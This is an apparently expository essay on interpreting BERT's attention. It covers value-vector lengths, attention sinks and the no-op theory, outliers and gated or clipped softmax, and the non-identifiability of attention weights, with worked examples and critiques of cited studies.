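The gradient test corresponds to the removal that leaves the word's weight alone, since it changes one weight and holds the others fixed. BERT itself can't do this. It can only change the scores that go into the softmax, and raising one score lowers every other weight. Write sᵢⱼ for the score of token j. The gradient with respect to a score is

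∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ gᵢ · (f(xⱼ) − yᵢ)

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives this in an equivalent form, and *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a fast way of computing attention, uses the same rule for training. The rule now subtracts the head's output yᵢ from the transformed vector f(xⱼ). If f(xⱼ) is zero, the gradient is −αᵢⱼ gᵢ · yᵢ, which can be large when the weight αᵢⱼ is large.

If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the two-token head's output, then g = 1. The gradient for the weight on [SEP] is 0.02, and the gradient for the weight on the word is 2, a hundred times as large. The gradients for the scores are 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.218) = −0.178 for [SEP] and 0.1 × (2 − 0.218) = 0.178 for the word. [SEP] therefore hardly matters when measured by the gradient for its weight, but it matters exactly as much as the word when measured by the gradient for its score, because any attention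 that [SEP] loses goes to the word.

Researchers can remove a token's contribution from a real model with or without rescaling the others. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses *Value Zeroing*, which sets a token's value vector to zero while a layer updates another token but leaves that layer's queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. This removes the contribution without rescaling the rest. Leave-one-out tests delete the token from the input, so every head divides its attention among the remaining tokens, and their vectors in later layers also change. The two methods can give different results for [SEP] without either being wrong.

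A ninefold change in one head's output also does not change the prediction ninefold, because that output is combined with the other heads' outputs and, through the residual connection, with the token's existing vector. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to the residual connection and normalisation. They found that a token's existing vector is usually much longer than what the heads add to it.

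### Contributions that cancel or reinforce one another

The length of a token's contribution doesn't show its direction, and long contributions in opposite directions can largely cancel. Suppose three tokens contribute 1.0, −0.9 and 0.2 to an output of 0.3. The first two contributions are the longest, but removing both changes the output only from 0.3 to 0.2. Small contributions in the same direction can also add up, so ten tokens that each contribute 0.1 outweigh a single token that contributes 0.5.

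Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) report in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that BERT's transformed vectors point in widely different directions, especially in the early layers, so their lengths alone are a poor guide to their sum. They also report that a few of the 768 entries in BERT's vectors tend to be disproportionately large, and the usual formula for length squares every entry. If one entry is 10 and the other 767 are 0.3, that one entry accounts for 59% of the squared length. Two tokens could then appear to contribute equally just because they share one unusual entry.

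Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that includes direction. They project each contribution onto the head's output and divide by the output's length:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖yᵢ‖) × cos(yᵢ, f(xⱼ))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The shares sum to 1, and a token that works against the output gets a negative share. Applied to the invented head from the first section, which was updating [CLS] for the review "dull", the measure gives:

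| Token | Weight | Length of contribution | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| dull | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The contribution vector of [SEP] is 40% as long as that of "dull", but its share of the output is less than a quarter as large because it points partly away from the output vector.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four models that generate text, including Llama-3.1-8B. They set the transformed vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking by attention weight alone was the least accurate way to identify important tokens. Including the vectors' length helped, and including their direction helped more. They did not test BERT, though the formula applies to any model with this kind of attention.

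Their results also show that a token can supply a small share of the output and still be necessary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average and supplies 14% of the output. Its vector is short and points slightly against those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone shrank this vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. The model's predictions became steadily worse, which suggests that the first token does more than absorb spare attention. They attribute this to cancellation, in which the short vector offsets part of the combined contribution of many weakly attended tokens. Their main comparison of rankings excluded sinks from removal. When they allowed sinks to be removed, zeroing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once.

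The Llama experiment is a reason for caution about the no-op interpretation of [SEP], but does not refute that interpretation. The gradient test covered small changes to single weights, while the Llama experiment removed a sink's contribution across 29 layers, and changes that are harmless one at a time can add up.

### Small contributions that later steps amplify

The effect of a contribution also depends on how the rest of the model uses it. As the gradient formula implies, a short vector in a direction to which the loss is very sensitive can matter more than a long vector in a direction that later layers don't use.

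The feed-forward network that follows attention can also change which token counts most. By then each token's vector mixes information from many tokens, and a nonlinear function need not preserve their proportions. For example, suppose a unit outputs zero for any input up to 1, and the excess over 1 for larger inputs. If one token contributes 0.95 to its input and another contributes 0.10, the unit outputs 0.05. Without the second token it would output zero, even though the first token supplied 90% of the input. BERT's nonlinear function is smoother, but it can have the same kind of effect.

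Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much the feed-forward network reorders contributions in BERT. They compared the contributions of all pairs of tokens before and after the network and subtracted the rank correlation from 1, so that 0 means no reordering. The average over BERT-base's layers was 0.21, with the largest changes in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The network particularly amplified contributions between pieces of the same word and between words that form a fixed expression.

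The steps that follow undo much of this reordering. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two largely restores the earlier proportions. Normalisation then shrinks the few entries that account for most of the change. The bypassing vector is less dominant in layers 10 and 11, close to the output that a classifier uses to predict a label.

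## Why heads give weight to tokens that contribute little

Many of BERT's heads give [SEP] a large attention weight but a short transformed vector. The most common explanation, the *no-op theory*, is that this combination lets a head leave a token's vector almost unchanged, which softmax otherwise makes difficult.

A head's weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to what the head does. For example, head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, so there is no relevant verb when it updates a word like "the". Its output would be close to zero if the tokens' contributions cancelled out, but they would have to cancel in every new text. The head can produce a near-zero output more reliably by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose transformed vector is close to zero. In BERT, [CLS] and [SEP] can serve this purpose because they are in every input.

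If the transformed vector of [SEP] is exactly zero, the weight on [SEP] only scales down the head's output. A weight of 0.9 reduces the output to a tenth of what it would be with [SEP] masked, and a weight of 0.1 leaves 90% of it. If the theory is right, a dark patch on [SEP] in a heat map means the head is adding little at the position attending to [SEP].

Similar patterns appear in the left-to-right models behind chatbots, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT is bidirectional, so each token can attend to all the others. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) mainly concerns left-to-right models, where the sink is usually the first token, but it also reports sinks at [SEP] in most layers of BERT-base. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a sink must both receive a large share of attention and carry little information.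 An attention map alone cannot identify a sink because it does not show how much information a token carries.

### Extreme values at [SEP] and punctuation

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, came to the no-op theory while working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and energy. Eight bits allow only 256 values. BERT produces outliers, a few extremely large numbers that force those 256 values to cover a huge range, so rounding erases the differences between ordinary numbers.

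Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a GLUE task and recorded the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 10 and 11. They counted any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. The outliers occurred in only a few of the output vectors' 768 dimensions, and over 97% of them were at [SEP] tokens, periods and commas.

They then examined one head. On some inputs it gave almost all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so its output was close to zero. On others it gave part of its attention to ordinary words and updated only some of the tokens. They chose this head because the entry with the most outliers, number 180, falls in the third block of 64 entries, which they match with the third head. That is a weak reason for choosing it, since each head's matrices read all 768 entries. But the head's behavior agrees with the attention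 counts of Clark and colleagues and the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues.

Their explanation connects the outliers to softmax, which never produces a weight of exactly zero. To bring the other weights close to zero, the score of [SEP] has to be far above the rest. Take an input of 128 tokens in which one [SEP] has a high score and the other 127 tokens have equal, lower scores:

| Attention on [SEP] | Required lead in score | Required lead before dividing by 8 |
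|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.4 | 76 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 94 |
| 99.99% | 14.1 | 112 |

Large entries in a token's vector can produce such leads, but the normalisation at the end of each layer limits their size. When it scales 768 numbers to a variance of 1, no entry can exceed 27.7. To reach 10 after scaling, an entry must start out about 11 times as large as the spread of the others. Reaching 20 takes a ratio of about 29, and reaching 25 takes about 58. The feed-forward network just before the normalisation therefore has to output extreme values to produce entries this large.

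Training also keeps pushing these values up. The gradient for a score contains the attention weight as a factor, and softmax never makes that weight zero, so there is always some gradient to widen the gap. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore expect outliers to grow the longer a model trains.

### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If this explanation is right, heads that can output zero directly should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by pre-training BERT-base from scratch with one of two changes to its attention.

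*Clipped softmax* stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

α′ = clip((ζ − γ)α + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and any weight below 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The weights no longer have to sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, which clipping reduces to zero, so the head's output is zero without a sink token to absorb the attention.

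*Gated attention* keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. A small learned layer computes this number from the vector of the token the head is updating. The extra parameters make up less than 0.009% of the model.

| BERT-base | Standard softmax | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| Largest value in attention output | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
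| Perplexity after 8-bit quantization | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the hidden words, so lower is better. Both changes made the outliers much smaller without reducing accuracy. Quantization severely degraded the standard model but hardly affected the other two.

The effect of the settings also matched the theory. With γ = −0.003, clipping removes only weights below 0.003, less than an even share of 0.008, and the largest value fell only from 735 to 688. Clipping only at the top, which lets weights reach exactly 1 but not 0, also made little difference, so the improvement came from letting weights reach 0.

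This is the most direct support for the no-op theory in BERT, because changing the supposed cause produced the predicted effect. Part of clipping's success might come from a side effect, since clipped weights pass back no gradient and so cannot drive outliers higher. But gating also worked, and it has no such cut-off. The main results measure outliers and accuracy, not how much attention [SEP] received.

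The result for clipping did not carry over to OPT, a small left-to-right model, where clipping made perplexity worse. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. Gating, however, cut OPT's largest value from 340 to 8.7.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in a language model with 15 billion parameters, much larger than BERT, training with a gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate acts after the softmax and does not alter the attention weights directly, so the drop must come from what the heads learned.

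A gate can replace a sink because the two do the same arithmetic. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a softmax with an extra learned term, exp(b), in its denominator. Each weight becomes

α̃ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ σ(ln Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) − b)

where sᵢₗ is the score of token l and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The second factor is the same for every token, so it acts as a gate on the whole head. A [SEP] token with a zero vector and a score of b has exactly this effect on the other tokens.

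*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested an extra term of this kind in a left-to-right model. The term absorbed most of the sink-like attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, even though the term should make a sink token unnecessary. Either heads do not always learn to use the term, or the first token does more than absorb spare attention.

Outlier values and sinks can also occur separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied left-to-right models that normalise vectors before each attention and feed-forward step. When they changed the normalisation to suppress the outliers, the sinks remained, so sinks in these models do not depend on outliers. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Sun and colleagues attribute the usual overlap to normalising before each step,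 but BERT normalises afterwards and has both, so their explanation does not directly apply to it. They also propose that sinks have a different function, biasing some heads towards nearby tokens.

### A task that requires a sink

Even if sinks can serve as no-ops, training might produce them for another reason. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for one task.

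Each input is a fixed start token followed by tokens with random content. One of these, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo designed the task to resemble the behavior of heads that others had found in real models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

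The theorem for a single softmax layer says that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some ordinary position a fixed share of the weight stays on the random tokens, however small the error becomes.
2. The output there must be close to zero. The tokens' content is random and independent, so their contributions cannot reliably cancel, and the transformed vectors of these tokens must themselves be close to zero.
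3. A transformed vector does not depend on which token the head is updating, so the same tokens also contribute almost nothing at the trigger.
4. The head then cannot output their average at the trigger, so its error cannot approach zero.

Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. The layer replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides the results by the number of tokens so far. These weights don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be zero. In experiments with inputs of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not.

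The proof for several layers guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more ordinary positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had no sink.

The theorem does not cover BERT, because it concerns left-to-right models that consist only of attention layers. Its proof compares short beginnings of inputs and relies on later tokens having no effect on them, but in BERT every later token can affect every earlier one. The basic conflict between steps 2 and 3 would still arise in a BERT head that must sometimes collect information from ordinary words and sometimes add nothing, but it is unproven whether that conflict forces a sink there.

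### How short a sink's vector must be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a result that applies to any softmax head, including BERT's. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, its output is no longer than δ, and no token's transformed vector is longer than V. The other tokens together contribute a vector no longer than εV, so the sink's contribution can be no longer than δ + εV. Dividing by its weight gives

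‖f(xₛ)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For V = 2 and δ = 0.1, a sink with 90% of the attention must have a vector no longer than 0.33. At 99%, the limit is 0.12. If the sink gets all the attention and the output is exactly zero, the sink's vector must also be zero.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, derive the minimum weight a head must give a token with a short vector to keep the head's output small. If that vector's length is at most c₀, and every weighted average of the other vectors has length at least c₁, then keeping the output's length to at most δ requires a weight of at least (c₁ − δ)/(c₀ + c₁). This is 88% when c₀ = 0.02, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The condition on the averages means that the other vectors cannot cancel each other out, and it may fail in BERT, whose transformed vectors point in widely different directions.

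Cancellation could therefore produce a no-op without a sink, but training does not seem to lead to that solution easily. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to return some random vectors unchanged and output zero for others. In every run they tested, the head learned a sink with a vector close to zero.

They also found sinks that are not no-ops. In DINOv2, a bidirectional model for images, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, other sinks had vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every part of the image. Fesser and colleagues call this *broadcasting*. The two kinds look the same on an attention map, so they altered the model to tell them apart:

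| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcasting sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Remove the attention to the sink | Disruptive | Large effect |
| Substitute the sink's vector from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary vector |

The results for no-op sinks match the arithmetic for [SEP] in the previous section. The sink's vector hardly matters, but taking attention away from it does, because that attention goes to tokens with longer vectors. The last row suggests that a broadcasting sink mostly adds a fixed vector instead of a summary of the image. When Fesser and colleagues trained another image model with gates, the no-op sinks disappeared, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A gate that removes the need for no-ops can therefore increase the total number of sinks.

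Diffusion language models, the closest relatives of BERT among recent text generators, also have short value vectors for sink tokens. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others in each of two such models. The average length of the value vectors was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The sinks are often mask tokens, which the model fills in as it writes, so the sinks have to move.

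Zhang and colleagues then gave diffusion models a permanent sink, an extra token that every other token can attend to but that attends only to itself. On a set of easy science questions, the sink raised the score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 44.7% to 55.5%, and that of a model with 1.5 billion from 65.5% to 68.2%. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start. Gates helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's score to 53.0%, so a gate and a sink token can train very differently even though they can do the same arithmetic. Both models started from left-to-right models without gates, which may have put the gates at a disadvantage.

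A token may make a good sink partly because it attends only to itself, which keeps other tokens' content out of its vector. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a result consistent with this idea in Pythia-1b, a left-to-right model. In short sequences that repeated one word, such as "home", with a single different word among the repeats, the different word and the token after it received less attention than the repeated words. The vectors of those two tokens mix the content of both words. BERT's [SEP] takes in little content from other words, because more than 90% of its attention goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

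Ruscio and colleagues propose another role for sinks, as fixed reference points that help a model keep the directions of its vectors consistent. In their account, left-to-right models like Llama have one such point, the start token, while BERT has one at each end of the text. Their analysis treats attention maps as networks and measures how tokens connect. But the no-op and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2 show that similar maps can come from different computations, so maps alone cannot establish this role.

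### Do sinks suppress other tokens?

Cunningham and Cirone reject the idea that sinks are passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model, the first token's vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other tokens' vectors, which have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also finds slightly negative cosines between sinks and other tokens in left-to-right models.

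They argue that the vectors other than the sink's share a direction, so the contributions of many weakly attended tokens add up to a drift that carries no useful information, and that the sink offsets this drift.

A rough calculation shows that even a short vector could do this. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2, and many other tokens with vectors of length 1 share the remaining 0.3 equally. With the cosines above, the other tokens add 0.134 in their shared direction and the sink subtracts 0.063, which cancels nearly half of the drift.

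Cunningham and Cirone also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets less than all of the attention, which they read as a sign of active suppression. In the same example, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.75, with a length of 0.14, compared with 0.20 at a weight of 1. But the output would still be shortest at a weight below 1, at 0.83, if the sink's vector were perpendicular to the others instead of opposed. The position of the minimum is therefore weak evidence of opposition.

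Their main evidence is the test described in the previous section, in which shrinking the first token's vector in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions worse. They also looked at heads with short outputs. These outputs normally pointed away from the direction that the other tokens share, but when the sink's vector was set to zero, they pointed along that direction, as the suppression account predicts.

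The damage to the predictions has another possible explanation. Llama's start token can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer is the same for every text. The sink adds this fixed vector to each head's output in proportion to its weight, and later layers were trained with it present. Removing this vector from 29 layers might harm the predictions whatever its direction. The test changed the vector's length but not its direction, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

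The Llama result is consistent with the measurements on BERT, since the sink contributes little to the output in both models. The results differ on whether that small contribution can be ignored. BERT may also need this kind of sink less, because each of its heads adds a constant, bⱽ, to every value vector. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output includes all of bⱽ however the attention is distributed. Llama's heads have no such constant, so a sink is one of the few ways they can add a fixed vector to their output.

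The gradient test on BERT covered only one attention weight at a time. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues ran the equivalent of the Llama test, which would set the vectors of [SEP] to zero throughout BERT. The closest evidence from a bidirectional model comes from DINOv2, where zeroing the no-op sinks had little effect, but DINOv2 processes images, not text.

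## When different attention weights give exactly the same output

An attention head can give the same output with very different attention weights. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. With attention weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), its output is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. With weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the output is also 1.0. On a heat map, the middle token would be the lightest of the three in the first case and by far the darkest in the second, but every later step of the model gives the same result.

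Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's attention weights for a given input *identifiable* if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that BERT's weights are not identifiable when the input is long. Researchers can still read the weights directly from the model, but the proof limits what a heat map of them can explain. If many sets of weights give exactly the same output, their heat maps differ in ways that do not affect that output. Short transformed vectors also make heat maps misleading, but this problem arises even when every vector is long.

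### The proof

Put the transformed vectors of an n-token text into a matrix T, one row per token. If a is the row of weights that a head uses to update one token, the head's output is aT. Now take any row of numbers v for which vT = 0. Adding v to the weights changes nothing, because (a + v)T = aT. All such rows together form the *left null space* of T. Brunner and colleagues show that this space contains rows that turn one valid set of weights into another:

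1. *The rank bound.* A transformed vector has 768 numbers, but the head computes it from a value of only 64. At most 64 rows of T can therefore be linearly independent, and the null space has at least n − 64 dimensions.
2. *Weights must sum to 1.* The entries of v must therefore sum to 0. This adds one equation, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least n − 65.
3. *Weights must stay positive.* Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough multiple of v cannot push any of them below zero. The largest allowed multiple is the smallest value of aᵢ/|vᵢ| among the negative entries of v.

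In the example, v = (1, −2, 1). Its entries sum to 0, and 1 × 0 − 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0. Adding 0.1 × v to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting 0.4 × v from it gives (0, 1, 0). Both of these rows of weights, and every row on the line between them, give an output of 1.0.

For BERT-base, the number of free directions depends only on the length of the input:

| Tokens in the input | Guaranteed free directions for each updated token |
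|---|---|
| 65 or fewer | 0 |
| 66 | 1 |
| 128 | 63 |
| 512 (BERT's maximum) | 447 |

The weights can still affect the output. With 128 tokens, a row of weights can change in 127 independent directions while summing to 1. At least 63 of these leave the output unchanged, but up to 64 change it. In the small example, moving from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) raises the output from 1.0 to 1.6.

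The free directions may also allow only small changes to the weights. Brunner and colleagues point out that this can happen when some weights are close to zero. If the weights in the example are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the first token's weight can range only from 0.85 to 0.925, so it remains the largest in every alternative. But if the vectors are −1, 0 and 1 and the weights are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the middle weight can fall to zero, because (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives the same output. A large weight on [SEP] can therefore be moved to other tokens only if a mixture of their vectors can replace the [SEP] vector. Brunner and colleagues prove that alternatives exist but do not measure how far BERT's weights could move.

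### Effective attention

To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part inside the null space of T and a part perpendicular to it. They call the perpendicular part *effective attention*:

a_eff = a − (projection of a onto the left null space of T)

The part inside the null space adds nothing to the output, so a_eff T = aT. Both rows in the opening example have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0.

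These numbers sum to 0.6, not 1. Effective attention can also be negative, because Brunner and colleagues deliberately left out the two constraints on the weights. They argue that the sign may be informative and that a constrained version would include parts that do not affect the output.

Effective attention is the row of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the head's output. It therefore spreads weight across tokens with similar vectors. If a head gives 0.7 to one token and 0.1 to another with the same vector, and no other token contributes, both get an effective attention of 0.4. The output stays the same, but the map no longer shows that the head took most of its information from the first token.

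If a token's transformed vector is zero, its effective attention is zero whatever its weight. The token still has an effect, because its weight leaves less for the other tokens. Effective attention therefore doesn't capture this effect, and neither does the gradient test.

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for pre-trained BERT-base on the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. For inputs shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to the raw weights. For longer inputs, the correlation between the two fell as length increased, as the proof predicts. The raw weights' peak in attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, and so did their sharp peak for periods and commas between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas still generally received more effective attention than [CLS] or [SEP].

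This agrees with the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for [SEP]. But effective attention can be negative, so an average near zero doesn't mean the individual values are small. A head with an effective attention to [SEP] of 0.3 in one place and −0.3 in another averages zero.

Brunner and colleagues examined one layer 4 head's attention on a passage about "military brats", the children of soldiers. Most of the raw attention went to [CLS], [SEP] and nearby words. In the effective attention, [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared, and the largest value away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away, which refers to the same children as the verb's own object. Brunner and colleagues caution against relying much on this single example.

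### Effective attention in fine-tuned BERT

Sun and Marasović (2021) ran a larger test in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, using BERT-base fine-tuned separately on five GLUE tasks. They reused the image classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained to sort attention maps by shape. Vertical stripes mostly indicate attention to the special tokens, and blocks are supposed to indicate attention within one of two sentences.

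| Task | Vertical: raw | Vertical: effective | Block: raw | Block: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

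Vertical maps became much rarer on every task except film reviews. Sun and Marasović also looked at what [CLS] attends to in the last layer. With raw attention, [SEP] was one of the two most attended kinds of token on four of the five tasks. With effective attention, [SEP] no longer dominated, again except on film reviews, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more attention.

They interpret the increase in blocks as a sign that effective attention shows more of what the model uses for its task. The results on film reviews cast doubt on this. A block means attention within one of two sentences, and each input in that task is a single sentence, yet the classifier labelled 38.5% of the raw maps as blocks. Kovaleva and colleagues trained the classifier on raw attention maps, which never contain negative values, so it may also be unreliable on effective attention, which can.

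Brunner and colleagues report that the paraphrase examples in the development set have 26 to 92 tokens, with an average of 58. For the many examples with no more than 64 tokens, effective attention should normally equal raw attention, but the share of vertical maps fell by more than half. Padding, the blank tokens that programs often add to bring short inputs up to a fixed length, could explain this. Blank tokens receive no attention, but Sun and Marasović define the input length as the maximum length. If they included the blank tokens in the calculation, they would have created extra null directions and changed the effective attention of the real tokens, even where the real weights were identifiable.

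[CLS] kept about the same attention under both measures, whereas its attention had vanished in the "military brats" example and it contributed little in Kobayashi and colleagues' data. Sun and Marasović suggest that [SEP] matters for pre-training and [CLS] only for the fine-tuned task, but next-sentence prediction in pre-training also relies on [CLS]. The studies used different texts as well as different versions of the model, so fine-tuning may not explain why they disagree.

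### Keeping the sum at 1

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that a faithful explanation must support claims of the form "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different". Such claims are false when other weights give the same output. Naim and Asher accept this objection to raw attention but find effective attention hard to interpret, because its values do not behave like shares. Their alternative, *efficient attention*, removes only null directions whose entries sum to 0, so the result still sums to 1. Both rows in the opening example become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

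They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which is false. For vectors 0, 1 and 2 and weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the only direction to remove is (1, −2, 1), which leaves (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). These values sum to 1 and give the original output, 0.15, but the last one is negative. So although efficient attention has unique values for each head output, those values can't always be read as shares.

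Naim and Asher tested older text classifiers with a single attention layer, not BERT. Replacing the weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions on four datasets. The algebra guarantees this result apart from rounding errors, so the test only confirms that the computation works.

Identifying the weights from a head's output is also easier than from a prediction, because many different head outputs can lead to the same label. Researchers have searched for and found very different weights that give nearly equal predictions. Efficient attention does not rule this out, because it is unique only for a given head output.

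### Short inputs

Many of the sentences people give to BERT have fewer than 65 tokens, and the proof doesn't guarantee that alternative weights exist for them. If the transformed vectors are linearly independent, no other weights give the same output. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses this uniqueness to identify a network of attention layers from its responses to chosen inputs. One step recovers a head's weights from its output by inverting the matrix of values with an added column of ones. This works when the number of tokens is one more than the dimension of the values, which would be 65 tokens for BERT-base.

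Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, limited their study of BERT to such inputs, using 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens, with a median of 34. They argue that attention weights are a sound guide to what a head does with the vectors it receives, but not to the influence of the original words, which earlier layers have already mixed. In support, they compared each weight with the gradient of the head's output with respect to the incoming vector, and found a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of the heads.

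Attention weights and gradients are almost bound to correlate, because the gradient for every token except the one the head is updating contains the attention weight as a factor. That gradient can be large even when the token's transformed vector is zero, so the correlation is not evidence that heavily weighted tokens contribute much.

Attention weights can misrepresent a token's contribution even when no other weights give the same output. The earlier two-token head gave 0.9 to [SEP], whose vector has length 0.02, and 0.1 to a word whose vector has length 2. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the weights are unique and effective attention is also 0.9 and 0.1, but the word's contribution is 11 times as long as [SEP]'s. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that in BERT, effective attention matches the raw weights on short inputs, while contribution lengths differ from the raw weights at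 every input length.

Their measurements of [SEP] came from texts averaging 122 tokens. For short inputs, the best evidence is the grammar test from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, in which the weights did worse than random scores until the vectors' lengths were included. The test's sentences are too short for non-identifiability to be the main reason for the weights' poor performance.

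### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

The proof assumes that attention weights can be chosen freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step. Queries and keys in BERT-base have 64 numbers each, so the n × n matrix of scores that enters the softmax has a rank of at most 64. Such a head can produce an alternative set of weights only if the matrix of their logarithms can be reduced to rank 64 or less by adding a constant to each row, which does not change the softmax output.

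Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to classify film reviews. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. The attention scores needed to produce these weights always had full rank, which is more than 64, so no head with 64-dimensional keys could have produced them.

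The experiment rules out typical alternative weights, but not all of them, because a random construction would almost never produce a low-rank matrix. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that suitable alternatives exist if the softmax is left out, but they only postulate that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable when it is included.

The opening example shows that different weights can still give the same output under this restriction. Suppose each key is a single number, and the three tokens have keys of 0, 1 and 0. A query of −0.69 gives the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and a query of 2.08 gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Both produce an output of 1.0. With keys of 0, 1 and 2 instead, the output always rises as the query grows, so only equal weights give 1.0. Whether a head has alternative weights can therefore depend on its keys.

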